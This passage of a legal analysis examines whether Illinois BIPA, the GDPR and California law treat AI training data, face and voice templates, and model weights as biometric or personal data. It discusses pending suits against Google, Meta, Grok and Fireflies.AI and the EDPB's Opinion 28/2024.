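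A voice recording can still identify a customer after the account name is removed, because anyone with another recording of the customer can compute templates from both and compare them. Separating the data from the account might also make the data harder to delete, because the company may no longer be able to find a customer's recordings when the customer asks it to delete them.

A service can work without keeping original recordings for years. Listnr, a small voice-generation service, keeps raw audio and video uploads for 30 days by default. PatientDesk, as described earlier, deletes them seven days after training an adapter.

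The hardest case to assess is ProducerAI, a Google music tool whose users can upload vocals. In its privacy notice, Google tells them that "the models may extract a biometric voiceprint from your vocal recording". Musicians suing Google in federal court in Illinois allege that it trained Lyria, its music generator, on their recordings, and they cite the notice as confirmation that its music systems extract voiceprints. In a June brief asking the court to dismiss the lawsuit, Google (2026) quoted the sentence and called the musicians' use of it misleading, arguing that the notice applies only to recordings that ProducerAI users upload and has nothing to do with the musicians or their works.

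Google seems right that the sentence doesn't show how it trained Lyria. But the sentence does show that at least one Google music product may make voiceprints from uploaded singing, and that Google's lawyers thought it necessary to tell users. If Google makes a voiceprint of an Illinois user of ProducerAI, BIPA would require it to state how long it will keep the voiceprint and to get a written release before making it.

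### Turning stored data into training data

A company that lawfully collected a picture may still break the law by using it for a new purpose. Photobucket, a photo storage site, changed its privacy policy so it could sell pictures in dormant accounts as training data for generative AI. According to Biometric Update's *US courts training plaintiffs and defendants on repurposing biometric data*, users sued in a proposed class action in December 2024, citing BIPA and laws in several other states.

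The plaintiffs allege that Photobucket emailed the owners of dormant accounts, asking them to consent or face deletion. They say that links labelled for deleting their data led to pages for accepting the new terms, and that Photobucket treated anyone who ignored the emails for 45 days as having agreed. Photobucket told at least one Illinois user that it might already have sold his biometric data. The plaintiffs also sued the buyers, whom they had not yet named. More than 100 million users could be eligible for damages.

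If Photobucket treated silence as consent, as alleged, its defence on consent would be weak. BIPA requires a written release, and an unanswered email is not one. Under the GDPR, silence and inactivity don't count as consent either. BIPA's three-year limit would also be a problem, because Photobucket should already have destroyed any face scans from accounts dormant for longer, leaving none of them to sell.

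The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving that anyone scanned faces. Photobucket stored photographs, which BIPA excludes, so under that act the plaintiffs probably have to show that Photobucket or a buyer measured the faces in them.

Liability also depends on how a company reuses the data. In a separate case, plaintiffs sued Google over its use of IBM's Diversity in Faces, a dataset built from photographs. A federal judge in California let them pursue the claim that Google had collected their biometrics without consent, but dismissed the claim that it had unlawfully profited from them. Google had argued that training an algorithm on the data was not the kind of profit the act forbids. Companies that sell face data for training may therefore face a profit claim that companies training on it themselves can avoid.

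Likeness detection is a more delicate case because people enroll in it to protect themselves from AI. Before the tool opened to YouTube's Partner Program in January 2026, experts objected that Google's general privacy policy allowed the company to train AI models on public content, including biometric information. YouTube replied that it had never trained on data collected for likeness detection. It had no plans to change the policy but was considering clearer wording in the product, according to Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used in AI*.

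The current help page is clearer. Google asks enrolled people separately whether it may use their face and voice templates to improve its detection models, and they can withdraw that permission. It won't train generative models on the enrollment data without consent. This is roughly what the Illinois and European rules on the purposes of data use call for, as long as refusing doesn't affect the service. Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) reports that YouTube has begun opening the tool to any adult who provides a selfie and an ID, so these terms now matter to more people.

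Part of Google's request still looks premature. At sign-up, it asks people to let it process the audio from their videos so that it can search for their voices later, but as of May the tool found only faces. Under data minimization, Google would have no reason to make voice templates until the voice search exists.

The tool also has to scan the faces of everyone in new uploads, including children, to find the few who enrolled. Google discards the other scans immediately, and its legal basis for them is "legitimate interests", not consent. Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests, so this is lawful in Europe only if scanning a stranger's face to rule them out doesn't count as processing it for identification. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considered a similar example in its guidelines on video devices, in which a hotel scans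 every guest's face to spot VIPs who have consented. The board concluded that the other guests would have to consent too.

A company can also treat the same face differently depending on how the user submits it. Google's limits on training with avatar recordings, described in the first section, also apply on YouTube. But Google stores uploads to Flow, its video-making tool, until the user deletes them, and uses them to develop its products and machine learning technologies (Google, 2026). A user who uploads a portrait to Flow may get much the same video as one who enrolls an avatar, but with far weaker limits on what Google does with the picture.

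### Grok: uploads without enrollment

Most people wouldn't describe asking a chatbot to edit a selfie as enrolling their face, and the chatbot may never show them a consent screen. In October 2026 Cesar Padilla, an Illinois resident, sued over Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI (called xAI until July, according to KQED). He alleges that Grok captured his biometrics from selfies he uploaded when asking for images such as a professional headshot. *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (MediaPost, 2026) reports his claim that the company collects and keeps such faceprints without written consent. The proposed class action is in federal court in Illinois, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*, and the allegations are unproven.

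A lot may depend on whether Grok computes a face template when it edits a picture or works directly from the whole image. The 2024 ruling in *Martell v. X Corp.* suggests how much detail a court might want. According to Google's June brief, the plaintiff alleged that software must have scanned people's faces because it turned uploaded photographs into digital fingerprints. The judge dismissed the claim because making a fingerprint of a whole photograph doesn't necessarily involve measuring the face in it. Padilla's claim starts out stronger, since a headshot generator has to preserve the person's face, but that doesn't prove that Grok made a faceprint, much less that the company stored one.

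If Grok did make a faceprint, BIPA would require the company to destroy it once Grok delivered the headshot, not three years later, because the faceprint would have served its purpose. The company could still store the selfie in the chat history, because the act doesn't treat a photograph as a biometric identifier.

### Fireflies.AI: other people's meetings

A service can record the voices of people who never signed up for it. A plaintiff named Cruz sued Fireflies.AI, which makes an AI note-taker for online meetings, in federal court in Illinois on 18 December 2025. According to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Note-Takers, Biometric Privacy, and the Battle Over BIPA Damages*, Cruz alleges that a bot joined a virtual meeting at another participant's request, recorded the discussion and produced a transcript that attributed each statement to a speaker. Cruz, who had not signed up for any AI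 service, argues that this required Fireflies.AI to create and store voiceprints without the notice, consent and published retention policy that BIPA requires.

To separate the speakers in one meeting, software can compute voice templates, group the similar ones and discard them when the transcript is ready. The names can come from the meeting platform's list of participants. A service needs to keep voiceprints only to recognise the same person in a later meeting, so the most important facts for retention are whether Fireflies.AI kept them for that purpose, and for how long. Even temporary templates could break BIPA's consent rule, though, because it requires a release before a company collects an identifier.

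The person who invited the bot can't sign a release for everybody else. The bot would have to ask each participant before it began listening, or work without voice templates. Smith, Gambrell & Russell, a law firm that advises businesses, warns that the act can apply whenever a participant is in Illinois, wherever the company or the other participants are.

### Meta's voice translation in Illinois and Texas

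A company can avoid having to collect releases and delete data on schedule by not offering a feature where the rules are strict. In Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), from one of the voice professionals' lawsuits described in the first section, the plaintiffs allege that Meta did this with AI voice translation for Reels, its short videos. The feature dubs creators into another language in a voice close to their own. The plaintiffs say that Illinois and Texas are the only states where Meta has withheld it since launch, and that public reporting and Meta's own communications gave biometric and voice-rights law as the reason.

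The plaintiffs call this an admission that BIPA covers Meta's voice products. It is weaker evidence than an admission, because a company may avoid a state where it expects lawsuits even if it thinks it would win them, and Meta had already paid large settlements in both states. Meta may also have had a practical reason, since a creator can sign a release for their own voice, but a video often includes other people, who are in the same position as Cruz.

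Texas's AI exemption took effect in January 2026 and may well cover a feature that imitates a voice without identifying anyone. Yet the plaintiffs allege that Meta was still withholding the feature in Texas when they sued in May. If so, Meta may have doubted that it could safely rely on the exemption, or it may have had other reasons.

The plaintiffs' broader allegation is that Meta has no published retention schedule for biometric data from non-users in its training recordings, and no way for those people to request removal. They contrast this with the opt-out that Meta offered people in the EU and the UK after regulators objected to its use of their public content. The three-year limit may not help non-users, because someone who has never dealt with Meta has no last interaction to count from. Their only deadline would be when the purpose for collecting the data ends, and Meta could argue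 that this doesn't happen until it retires the models.

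## Does Illinois law treat model weights as holding faceprints and voiceprints?

No court appears to have answered this by early December 2026. Two groups, one of journalists and narrators and the other of musicians, have asked federal judges in Illinois to treat voices absorbed into a model as voiceprints, but neither seems to have had a ruling. In earlier cases about phones, drive-throughs and social networks, judges mostly asked whether somebody could use the data to identify a particular person. Some small files built for one person or speaker would probably meet that test. The shared weights of a modern voice model might too, but nobody seems to have published evidence that they do.

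### A word the legislature left undefined

BIPA covers biometric identifiers and biometric information. Biometric identifiers are the items listed in the last section, including voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Biometric information is any information "based on an individual's biometric identifier used to identify an individual", however a company captures, converts, stores or shares it.

That second definition, of biometric information, covers only information based on an identifier. Model weights otherwise seem to fit it, since training arguably converts recordings into another form and stores the result. But if a company trained a model directly on recordings and never made a voiceprint, the weights fall outside the definition unless they are themselves voiceprints.

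The legislature did not define "voiceprint", as Judge Susan Illston pointed out in the Northern District of California's *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Lawyers usually turn to two sources for a definition. *Black's Law Dictionary* describes a pattern that a machine makes by measuring vocal sounds to identify the speaker. The Illinois attorney general wrote in 2017 that a voiceprint is a record of mechanical measurement and differs from a simple recording. Under either definition, podcast recordings are not voiceprints. Training a speech generator involves a great deal of measurement, but its purpose is to produce speech, not to identify anyone, so it fits the dictionary definition badly.

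Claims about faces meet an extra obstacle because BIPA excludes photographs, and biometric information can't include anything derived from an excluded item. On a plain reading, the weights of a model trained on photographs can't be biometric information, so a plaintiff would have to show that they contain a scan of face geometry. The act has no such exclusion for voice recordings, which may be one reason the question about weights has come up first over voices.

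The question is much simpler for enrolled voices. Amazon Alexa customers who turn on Voice ID read several phrases aloud so that the device can learn to recognise them. *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025), a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, discusses a ruling that let 1.2 million of these customers sue together. They allege that enrolling created a voiceprint, and nobody has to search a general model to find out whether it exists.

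### The journalists' theory

Carol Marin, a Chicago broadcaster, and six other Illinois journalists and audiobook narrators sued Google on 11 May 2026. The same lawyers filed related suits against Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. In Loevy & Loevy's *Marin v. Alphabet, Inc* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Google took their voiceprints from recordings and that these are "encoded in the parameters" of Google's voice models, not held in a database. They also allege that the models reproduce the voiceprints in the audio they generate.

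A footnote gives the technical argument, which goes like this:

- Google's SoundStream software turns audio into short codes, called acoustic tokens. Google's own researchers wrote that these capture speaker characteristics.
- Google trains a language model to predict sequences of tokens. The plaintiffs allege that this embeds the features that identify each speaker in the model's weights.
- Google's Chirp 3 product turns a customer's sample into a "voice cloning key", a string of text that represents the voice. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the same process can produce something that identifies a speaker.

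The plaintiffs allege that Google processed its general training data the same way, but only "on information and belief", meaning they suspect it but can't yet prove it. They also point out that Google makes customers of its cloning products record a consent statement, and argue that the company therefore knew it needed consent.

The description of the tokens is accurate. ZONOS3-Mini, the openly released voice cloner described earlier, uses similar codes that also carry the speaker's identity. But a decoder can turn such codes back into the clip, so they are closer to a compressed recording than to a voiceprint, and the attorney general's definition excludes recordings.

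A model needs information about a speaker's voice to predict the next slice of a clip, but it can usually get that information from the earlier part of the same clip. This is how voice cloners imitate people who were never in their training data. The argument from prediction therefore doesn't establish that the weights hold a voiceprint. The cloning key doesn't establish it either, because Google makes the key from a sample that a customer supplies.

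There is some experimental evidence that weights retain a little about individual speakers. When Kim and colleagues retrained VoiceBox without ten of its speakers, the new model imitated those people slightly less well. So the original weights had learned something from the ten, but the researchers needed the retrained model to detect it.

In *Kogon v. Google*, the musicians argue that Google "could not have built" the singing in Lyria, its music generator, without extracting representations of human voices, and that those representations are voiceprints.

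### Google's answer

Google replied to the musicians in a June 2026 brief asking the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that a voiceprint must record the features that distinguish one person's voice from everyone else's, and that someone must be able to identify the person from it. Google says the musicians have shown neither.

On whether training recorded vocal features, Google argues that the musicians identify no training step that isolated one singer's voice. By their own account, Google anonymized the recordings, cut them up and mixed them together. Lyria can sing as a baritone or a soprano on request, but a model can learn what baritones generally sound like without keeping a record of any one baritone's voice.

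Google then turns to Magenta RealTime, a music model with 800 million weights that it released in June 2025. The musicians themselves call it an "open-weights cousin" of one of the Lyria models. Anyone can download, run and examine it, yet the musicians have not found a voiceprint in it, a recognisable singer in its output, or any part of its structure that would hold voiceprints.

This is a good argument about what the musicians have alleged, but weaker evidence about what the weights contain. Nobody can find a voice by reading through 800 million numbers, and nobody seems to have published a systematic search of the model's output for the singers it was trained on. The model has room to store information about a million singers' voices, but that doesn't show that it does. At four bytes per weight, it takes up 3.2 gigabytes. Google's older speech system needed only about 18 bytes to record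 how one speaker differed from the rest, so a million singers would take up 18 megabytes, less than 1% of the file. The comparison also depends on how alike the two models are. If Google trained Magenta RealTime on other recordings, or on little singing, finding no singers' voices in it would be almost no evidence about Lyria.

Google argues that BIPA doesn't cover data that nobody could use to identify the plaintiffs, relying on *Zellmer v. Meta*, discussed below. It also argues that a company must take some active step to collect a voiceprint, and that holding information someone could process into one is not enough.

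The judge could also end the case without deciding any of this. Google argues that federal copyright law overrides the BIPA claim, and that the musicians licensed their recordings when they accepted YouTube's terms. The licence argument seems weak against that claim, because permission to use a song isn't obviously the written release that the act requires.

Judge Sunil Harjani has the musicians' case. Judge April Perry has the journalists' case against Google, according to Law360's *Marin et al v. Alphabet, Inc. et al* (2026). In late July, Google and Meta asked to have the voice suits against them dismissed, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Neither judge appears to have ruled since.

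### How much a plaintiff has to allege

When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they add up to a plausible case. Plaintiffs who get past this stage can demand documents and testimony from the company, a process called discovery. A claim about weights depends almost entirely on reaching discovery, because the company has the training records.

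Shannon Carpenter alleged that an AI voice assistant collected his voiceprint when he ordered at a McDonald's drive-through in Lombard, Illinois, in early 2020. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation* (2022), Judge Charles Norgle held that pitch, volume, accent, age and similar traits are not individually voiceprints, since none of them identifies one person. He still let the claim over consent go ahead. He called it reasonable to infer, "though far from proven", that McDonald's had collected a voiceprint, because software that interprets an order analyses speech in a way that a recorder doesn't, and a McDonald's patent described a model trained on acoustic features.

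The journalists can say much the same about Google, whose models analyse speech in far more detail. But Carpenter also alleged that McDonald's used the system to recognise returning customers, which Norgle considered important. Somebody whose podcast ended up in a training set would have trouble alleging anything similar.

Judge Harjani was stricter in *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024). The plaintiff had uploaded a photograph to X, which ran it through PhotoDNA, a program that reduces each picture to a code, called a hash, so that it can be compared with the hashes of other pictures. The claim failed partly because, as the last section mentioned, hashing a whole picture doesn't imply measuring the face in it. According to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (2024), Harjani also accepted X's argument that nobody could use the hash to re-identify the man in the picture.

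The ruling matters more than most because Judge Harjani, who issued it, is also hearing the musicians' case. A model's weights depend on everything in its training set, much as PhotoDNA's hash depends on the whole photograph. He may therefore want the musicians to allege that something in Lyria is specific to one singer. Alleging that Google could not have built it otherwise probably won't be enough.

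An August 2026 ruling by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind both Harjani and Perry, makes things harder again for plaintiffs. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*, owners of Samsung phones and tablets complained that the photo gallery app makes a template of every face in their pictures to group the pictures by person. The court upheld the dismissal of their case, holding that a company possesses, collects or obtains biometric data only if it gains some control over the data, and that the owners had not plausibly alleged that their templates ever left their devices. Judge Lee compared the app to a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a face but doesn't give its manufacturer the portraits.

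The owners had cited a Samsung privacy policy under which the company "may collect" biometrics, but the court held that this did not show Samsung had collected theirs. The musicians suing over voice models rely on similar wording in the ProducerAI notice, where Google tells users that its models "may extract" a voiceprint. The court also acknowledged that companies know far more about their systems than customers do, but said that plaintiffs can learn a lot from patents and other public material and must use it to make a plausible case. That helps Google's argument about Magenta RealTime, because the model is publicly available for download.

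Control is less of an obstacle for the journalists than it was for the phone owners, because Google runs its voice models on its own servers. But controlling a model's weights doesn't necessarily mean controlling a voiceprint inside them. The Seventh Circuit found no allegation that Samsung could access, modify or use the face data. If nobody at Google could find or retrieve Carol Marin's voice in a model, Google could argue that it doesn't control her voice. The plaintiffs would presumably reply that Google uses her voice every time the model generates speech, but that depends on whether the model contains her voice.

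The Seventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that a face template is a biometric identifier. In 2024, before the owners amended their complaint, Judge Lindsay Jenkins had held that the act does not cover software that recognises faces without identifying individuals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Avoids BIPA Suit Over Photo Gallery Facial Recognition* (2024). If the act doesn't cover a template that sorts photographs by person, it is unlikely to cover the weights of a shared model, but the appeals court did not endorse that view. Three weeks after its ruling, the appeals court held that the act exempted a voice-ID contractor for a financial planning institution (Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026)). The Seventh Circuit has therefore yet to decide what makes data an identifier.

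### "BIPA applies if it could"

The most developed answer comes from California, from two cases against Meta.

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but friends uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's software computed a "face signature" from each one, a string of numbers representing that image of his face. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that BIPA protects people who aren't customers, which helps anyone whose voice a company took from the internet. But Zellmer lost because the judges concluded that face signatures can't identify anybody.

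This may seem odd, because an engineer would call a face signature a template, and templates are computed to be compared with one another. The law firm Mintz (2024) thinks the judges were persuaded partly by evidence that nobody could reverse-engineer the signature into something usable as an identifier later. The judges quoted a sworn statement to that effect with approval.

That is wrong as a general statement about templates. Researchers regularly use them to rebuild faces that recognisers match to the right person, as an earlier section described. The statement may have been true of Facebook's signatures, because an attacker would need access to Facebook's recogniser and Facebook presumably had no named template of a man without an account to compare them with. The outcome depended on the evidence in the record, so a plaintiff whose expert had inverted the defendant's templates could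 get a different result under the same legal rule.

Illinois judges don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, and Goldman (2024) wrote in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* that it is not ordinarily the leading authority on an Illinois statute. He expected BIPA litigation to slow down a lot if other courts followed the Ninth Circuit's decision. If they didn't, he thought the Illinois Supreme Court or the US Supreme Court might have to resolve the split.

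In the other case, Illinois resident Natalie Delgado sued Meta in August 2023, alleging that it had made a voiceprint from messages she dictated, voice recordings she sent and calls she made through Facebook or Messenger. The case has produced three rulings on what capability means.

In February 2024, Judge Illston refused to dismiss the central claims. Meta's terms of service specified California law, but she applied Illinois law because California's privacy act doesn't cover Illinois residents and lets individuals sue only after a security breach. Meta argued that it had never used Delgado's recordings to identify her. Illston replied that a voiceprint has only to be capable of identifying someone, in line with several Illinois judges, including Norgle. At that stage, the evidence of this capability was a Meta patent on recognising users by voice and a privacy notice about "voice recordings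 which may be used to identify you".

Delgado also alleged that Meta refined an acoustic model with a particular speaker's voice until the model could recognise that speaker, then trained it on many users. This was the closest any of these cases came to a claim about weights before 2026. Illston counted this allegation among those that were sufficient together, but didn't decide whether the trained model was itself a voiceprint.

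In January 2025, the parties in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* were disputing what evidence Meta had to provide. Meta had answered questions only about technology it had "set up" to analyse the voices of Illinois users. It argued that BIPA has nothing to do with whether a company could turn a recording into other data that could identify someone. In her discovery order, Judge Illston called capability a fundamental issue and told Meta to answer without the "set up" limit. She left the legal argument for later.

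Meta then asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a trial. Illston refused in May 2026, in a decision unsealed on 25 June (MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026)). Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a law firm's summary, quotes her as writing that "BIPA applies if it could". Delgado had evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through account data and systems that estimate which user is which. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrollment, but she declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

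In July she refused Meta permission to appeal immediately, saying that *Zellmer* had already settled the legal standard (MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026)). Both cases therefore apply the same rule to different facts. Meta convinced the judges in *Zellmer* that the data couldn't identify the plaintiff, but it didn't establish this beyond dispute in Delgado's case, which she still has to prove.

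### How far "could" reaches

Software can compute a voice template from almost any clear recording in a fraction of a second. If a company "could" identify somebody whenever further processing would let it do so, every recording held by a company with a speaker-recognition program would be a voiceprint. That would erase the attorney general's distinction between recordings and voiceprints, and the legislature presumably had a reason for writing "voiceprint" instead of "voice". But if the data had to identify a person without any processing, nothing would qualify, because even a fingerprint has to be compared with another one to identify somebody.

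The line has to fall somewhere between these, and where it falls matters a great deal for weights. Nobody can compare weights directly with a voice. To identify a person with them, somebody would have to generate speech or pictures, compute templates from the results and compare those with a sample from a known person. Google's point about information that "if processed in a certain way" might yield a voiceprint concerns this kind of process, and Meta made the same point in the discovery dispute.

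Courts could sensibly draw the line based on where the identifying information comes from, though no judge seems to have done so. When software computes a template from a podcast, the information comes from the podcast, so the software doesn't hold a voiceprint. When a model produces a particular narrator's voice without having received a sample of it, the information must come from the weights. This approach would avoid the absurd result that a cloner able to imitate anybody from a short clip holds everybody's voiceprint. A model that had retained a person's voice would still count, even if getting the voice out took several steps.

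### Faces built into a product

The suits over Diversity in Faces are the closest thing to a precedent on biometric data that is absorbed into a product. IBM built the dataset from photographs people had posted online and released it for face recognition research. Illinois residents whose pictures were in it sued IBM, and later sued Amazon, Microsoft and Google for using it.

In the IBM case, a federal judge in Illinois held in 2020 that the dataset, as alleged, contained measurements that could identify the plaintiffs, and that BIPA covered the collection of those measurements. Norgle quoted this ruling in the McDonald's case. The ruling also answers, at least at the pleading stage, the objection that BIPA excludes photographs, since the measurements that software takes from them may still be covered.

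In the Amazon and Microsoft cases, the plaintiffs also sued under the part of BIPA that forbids a company to sell or "otherwise profit from" biometric data. A federal court in Washington State held in 2021 that this ban can cover selling a product with biometric data so thoroughly built in that customers necessarily gain access to the data by using the product. The plaintiffs alleged that Amazon had used the dataset to build Rekognition, its face-matching service, and the court found this enough to infer that Amazon was spreading the data by selling the product. In the Microsoft case, the same court held that it isn't enough to allege that a company used biometric data to improve its technology and made its products more valuable.

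Illston relied on both rulings when she dismissed Delgado's profit claim. Delgado hadn't alleged that Meta had built her voiceprint into a product so that selling the product meant selling access to the voiceprint. The journalists' lawyers seem to have written their complaint with that test in mind, since they allege that the biometric data and the product have become "the same thing".

But none of these rulings establishes that weights contain anybody's biometrics. The court in the Amazon case had to assume that the allegations were true, and it never tested Rekognition. In 2022 the same judge ended both the Amazon and Microsoft cases because the companies' relevant conduct hadn't taken place mainly in Illinois. Companies that trained voice models in other states may well try the same defence. It was also much easier to bring a claim over the dataset than it would be over a model, because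 the dataset held separate measurements for each picture. In the Google case, described in the last section, the judge let the plaintiffs pursue the claim about collecting the data but not the one about profiting from it.

### What would show that weights can identify someone

The outcome of a capability test would depend heavily on the kind of weights. The table applies the results from earlier sections. Its right-hand column is a judgement, since no court has ruled on any of these cases.

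| Weights | How somebody could identify a person with them | Would they meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker's own row in an older speech generator | Generate speech from the row and compare it with known voices | Probably, if the developer had enough speech from the person. With 30 minutes each, the synthetic voices were much closer to the right speaker than to any other |
| An adapter trained on one person | Generate the face or voice and compare it | Probably. For a face, the company could argue that the adapter derives from photographs and that nobody scanned face geometry |
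| A shared image model | Ask for the person by name and compare the face | Possibly for people with hundreds of captioned pictures, almost certainly not for most private people |
| A shared voice or music model without speaker rows | Find the person's voice in speech generated without a sample | Unknown |

Reading some traits from the weights wouldn't be enough to show that they hold a faceprint or voiceprint. Han, Neri and colleagues could predict facial attributes from an adapter, but attributes such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick" describe many people. Norgle's reasoning about pitch and accent applies here too, although enough traits together might identify one person.

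A membership test wouldn't be enough by itself either, because it starts with a known person's recording, while identification usually starts with an unknown voice and looks for a name.

The most useful experiment for the journalists would be the one suggested earlier for voice cloners, which is to generate many voices without a voice sample and look for their own in the output. The main difficulty is chance matches. If the testers generate 100,000 voices and set the match threshold to allow one false match in 1,000, each plaintiff will match about 100 voices even if the model has never processed a recording of them. The results are therefore meaningful only when compared with those for similar people who weren't in the training data. If 50 such Chicago broadcasters also match about 100 voices each, then 100 matches for Marin would not be evidence that the weights had retained something about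 her, but 1,000 would be strong evidence.

Only Google can say which broadcasters weren't in the training data, and outsiders may not be able to run the underlying model without one of the preset voices that products use. The plaintiffs therefore probably can't do this experiment properly without discovery, but *G.T. v. Samsung* requires them to make a plausible case before they get it. The musicians can, however, run a crude version on Magenta RealTime today, and finding even one recognisable singer would greatly weaken Google's argument.

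If the case reaches discovery, Illston's order against Meta is a helpful example, since she made the company disclose what its technology could do, not only what it was set up to do. A similar order against Google would cover whether its engineers can recover a training speaker's voice from the model, even if no product does so.

Recognising a voice in a product by ear is weaker evidence. David Greene, a former host at the American broadcaster NPR, is suing Google over a voice in NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations. A California judge refused to dismiss the case in October 2026, according to Coats (2026), *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*. A product's voice could resemble a real person's because of the training data, an actor the company hired or chance. The resemblance may be enough for a likeness claim without showing that the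 weights hold a voiceprint.

### Templates made while preparing the training data

The plaintiffs may not need to rely on the weights, because developers often compute face or voice templates to clean their training data before training. These templates are much closer than weights are to what the legislature had in mind. As the first section described, the developers of ZONOS3-Mini computed such templates for voices, and HeyGen did something similar with faces. Networks built to tell people apart produce these templates, so the objection that nobody isolated an individual's features doesn't apply.

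If a template computed during data preparation counts as an identifier, a company without a written release violated the act when it computed the template, even if it deleted the template a second later and regardless of what the final model retained. *Zellmer* is the main obstacle to this argument because it requires an identifier to be capable of identifying someone, and a temporary string of numbers with no name attached may not be.

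The journalists have a better answer to that than Zellmer did. Audiobooks, podcasts and news broadcasts usually give the speaker's name in the title, the credits or the opening seconds. A company that computed a template from one of Lindsey Dorcus's audiobooks and recorded which file it came from could connect the template to her name. Under Illston's reasoning in *Delgado*, where account data supplied the link, that might well be enough. If the developer removed the names first, as the musicians themselves say Google did, and never kept the templates, the case would look much more like *Zellmer*.

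To support this theory, plaintiffs still need facts about what each company did. The technical footnote in the complaint against Google doesn't describe this step. It describes acoustic tokens, which don't separate a speaker's identity from the words or the sound of the room. Plaintiffs can more easily make the allegation against developers who publish detailed accounts of how they prepared their data than against those who publish nothing, at least until a judge orders those developers to explain.

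## Do European and Californian law treat model weights as personal data?

European and Californian law sometimes treat model weights as personal data. The EU's privacy regulators take the view that a model tuned to imitate one person's voice can never be anonymous, and that a large general model isn't anonymous if someone could extract a real person's data from it with reasonable effort. Since January 2025, California law has recognized that personal information can exist in an AI system that is capable of outputting it. Large shared models are the hardest to classify because the answer depends on experiments that developers rarely publish.

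If weights are personal data, a company needs a legal ground for keeping and running the model, and the GDPR's rules on storage and erasure apply to the model as well as to the face and voice files. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to them. Regulators accept this even where the developer broke the law during training, though they can still punish the developer for the training.

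### The European regulators' test

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model can fall within the definition, and that regulators have to examine each model.

The board treats models that developers build to reproduce people from the training data as a separate category that can't be anonymous. One of its two examples is a generative model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic their voice, which fairly describes a professional voice clone.

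Other models can hold personal data without anyone intending it. The board's word is "absorbed": the weights contain no recordings, but they may still carry information about a person that somebody can get out. Such a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the weights, including data that comes out only as a probable guess;
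- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Both have to be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used. On a plain reading, a model that reproduces one woman's portrait on request fails the test, even if everyone else in its training set is safe.

Regulators should assess both likelihoods by considering all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This includes the cost and time an attacker would need, what other information the attacker could get, the technology available, and who can reach the model. A model that anyone can download has to be more resistant to attack than one that only employees can use. The board also wants regulators to consider people who get access without the company intending it, such as thieves, and direct access to the weights. An output filter therefore reduces only the likelihood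 of obtaining personal data through queries.

Because the test takes account of technological developments, a model can count as anonymous one year and as personal data later without changing. For example, developers who pruned memorized pictures out of Stable Diffusion could reasonably have thought the pictures were gone until Kowalczuk and colleagues found other inputs that still produced them.

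### The evidence a developer should hold

The developer has to prove that its model is anonymous. If a regulator can't confirm this from the developer's documents, it can conclude that the developer has failed to demonstrate compliance, without extracting anybody's data. Plaintiffs in Illinois, by contrast, have to make a plausible case before they see any of the company's records.

No single item on the board's list of useful evidence settles the matter, whether it is present or missing. The list covers how the developer chose its sources and filtered out personal data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks, including membership tests, reproduction of training data and reconstruction. Passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the testers tried.

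One suggested item is the ratio of training data to weights. The extraction from Stable Diffusion showed that a few heavily repeated pictures can be recovered even when this ratio is reassuring.

HeyGen's claim that its weights hold no extractable biometric data follows the board's logic, but whether it is true depends on tests like these.

### What the opinion leaves out

The board did not analyse Article 9 of the GDPR, whose special categories include health data and biometric data used for identification. It only recalled a 2023 case against Meta at the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that if a company collects a set of data in one go and can't separate the sensitive items, even one such item brings the whole set under the prohibition on processing, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but it requires a clear,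 deliberate act by the person concerned, so a photograph that a friend posted wouldn't qualify.

Under the GDPR, a photograph or voice recording becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. Templates that developers compute while cleaning training data come closer to meeting this definition than model weights do. A collection of faces can also be sensitive for other reasons. The medical photographs in LAION, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, are health data whether or not anyone extracted biometric data from them.

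So a company could satisfy every point in the opinion and still have an Article 9 problem with its training set. It is unclear whether weights that yield a recognisable face are themselves biometric data. An adapter seems to fit that definition, because it results from technical processing and allows identification. But its purpose is to depict the person, which probably keeps it outside Article 9.

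### Hamburg's contrary view

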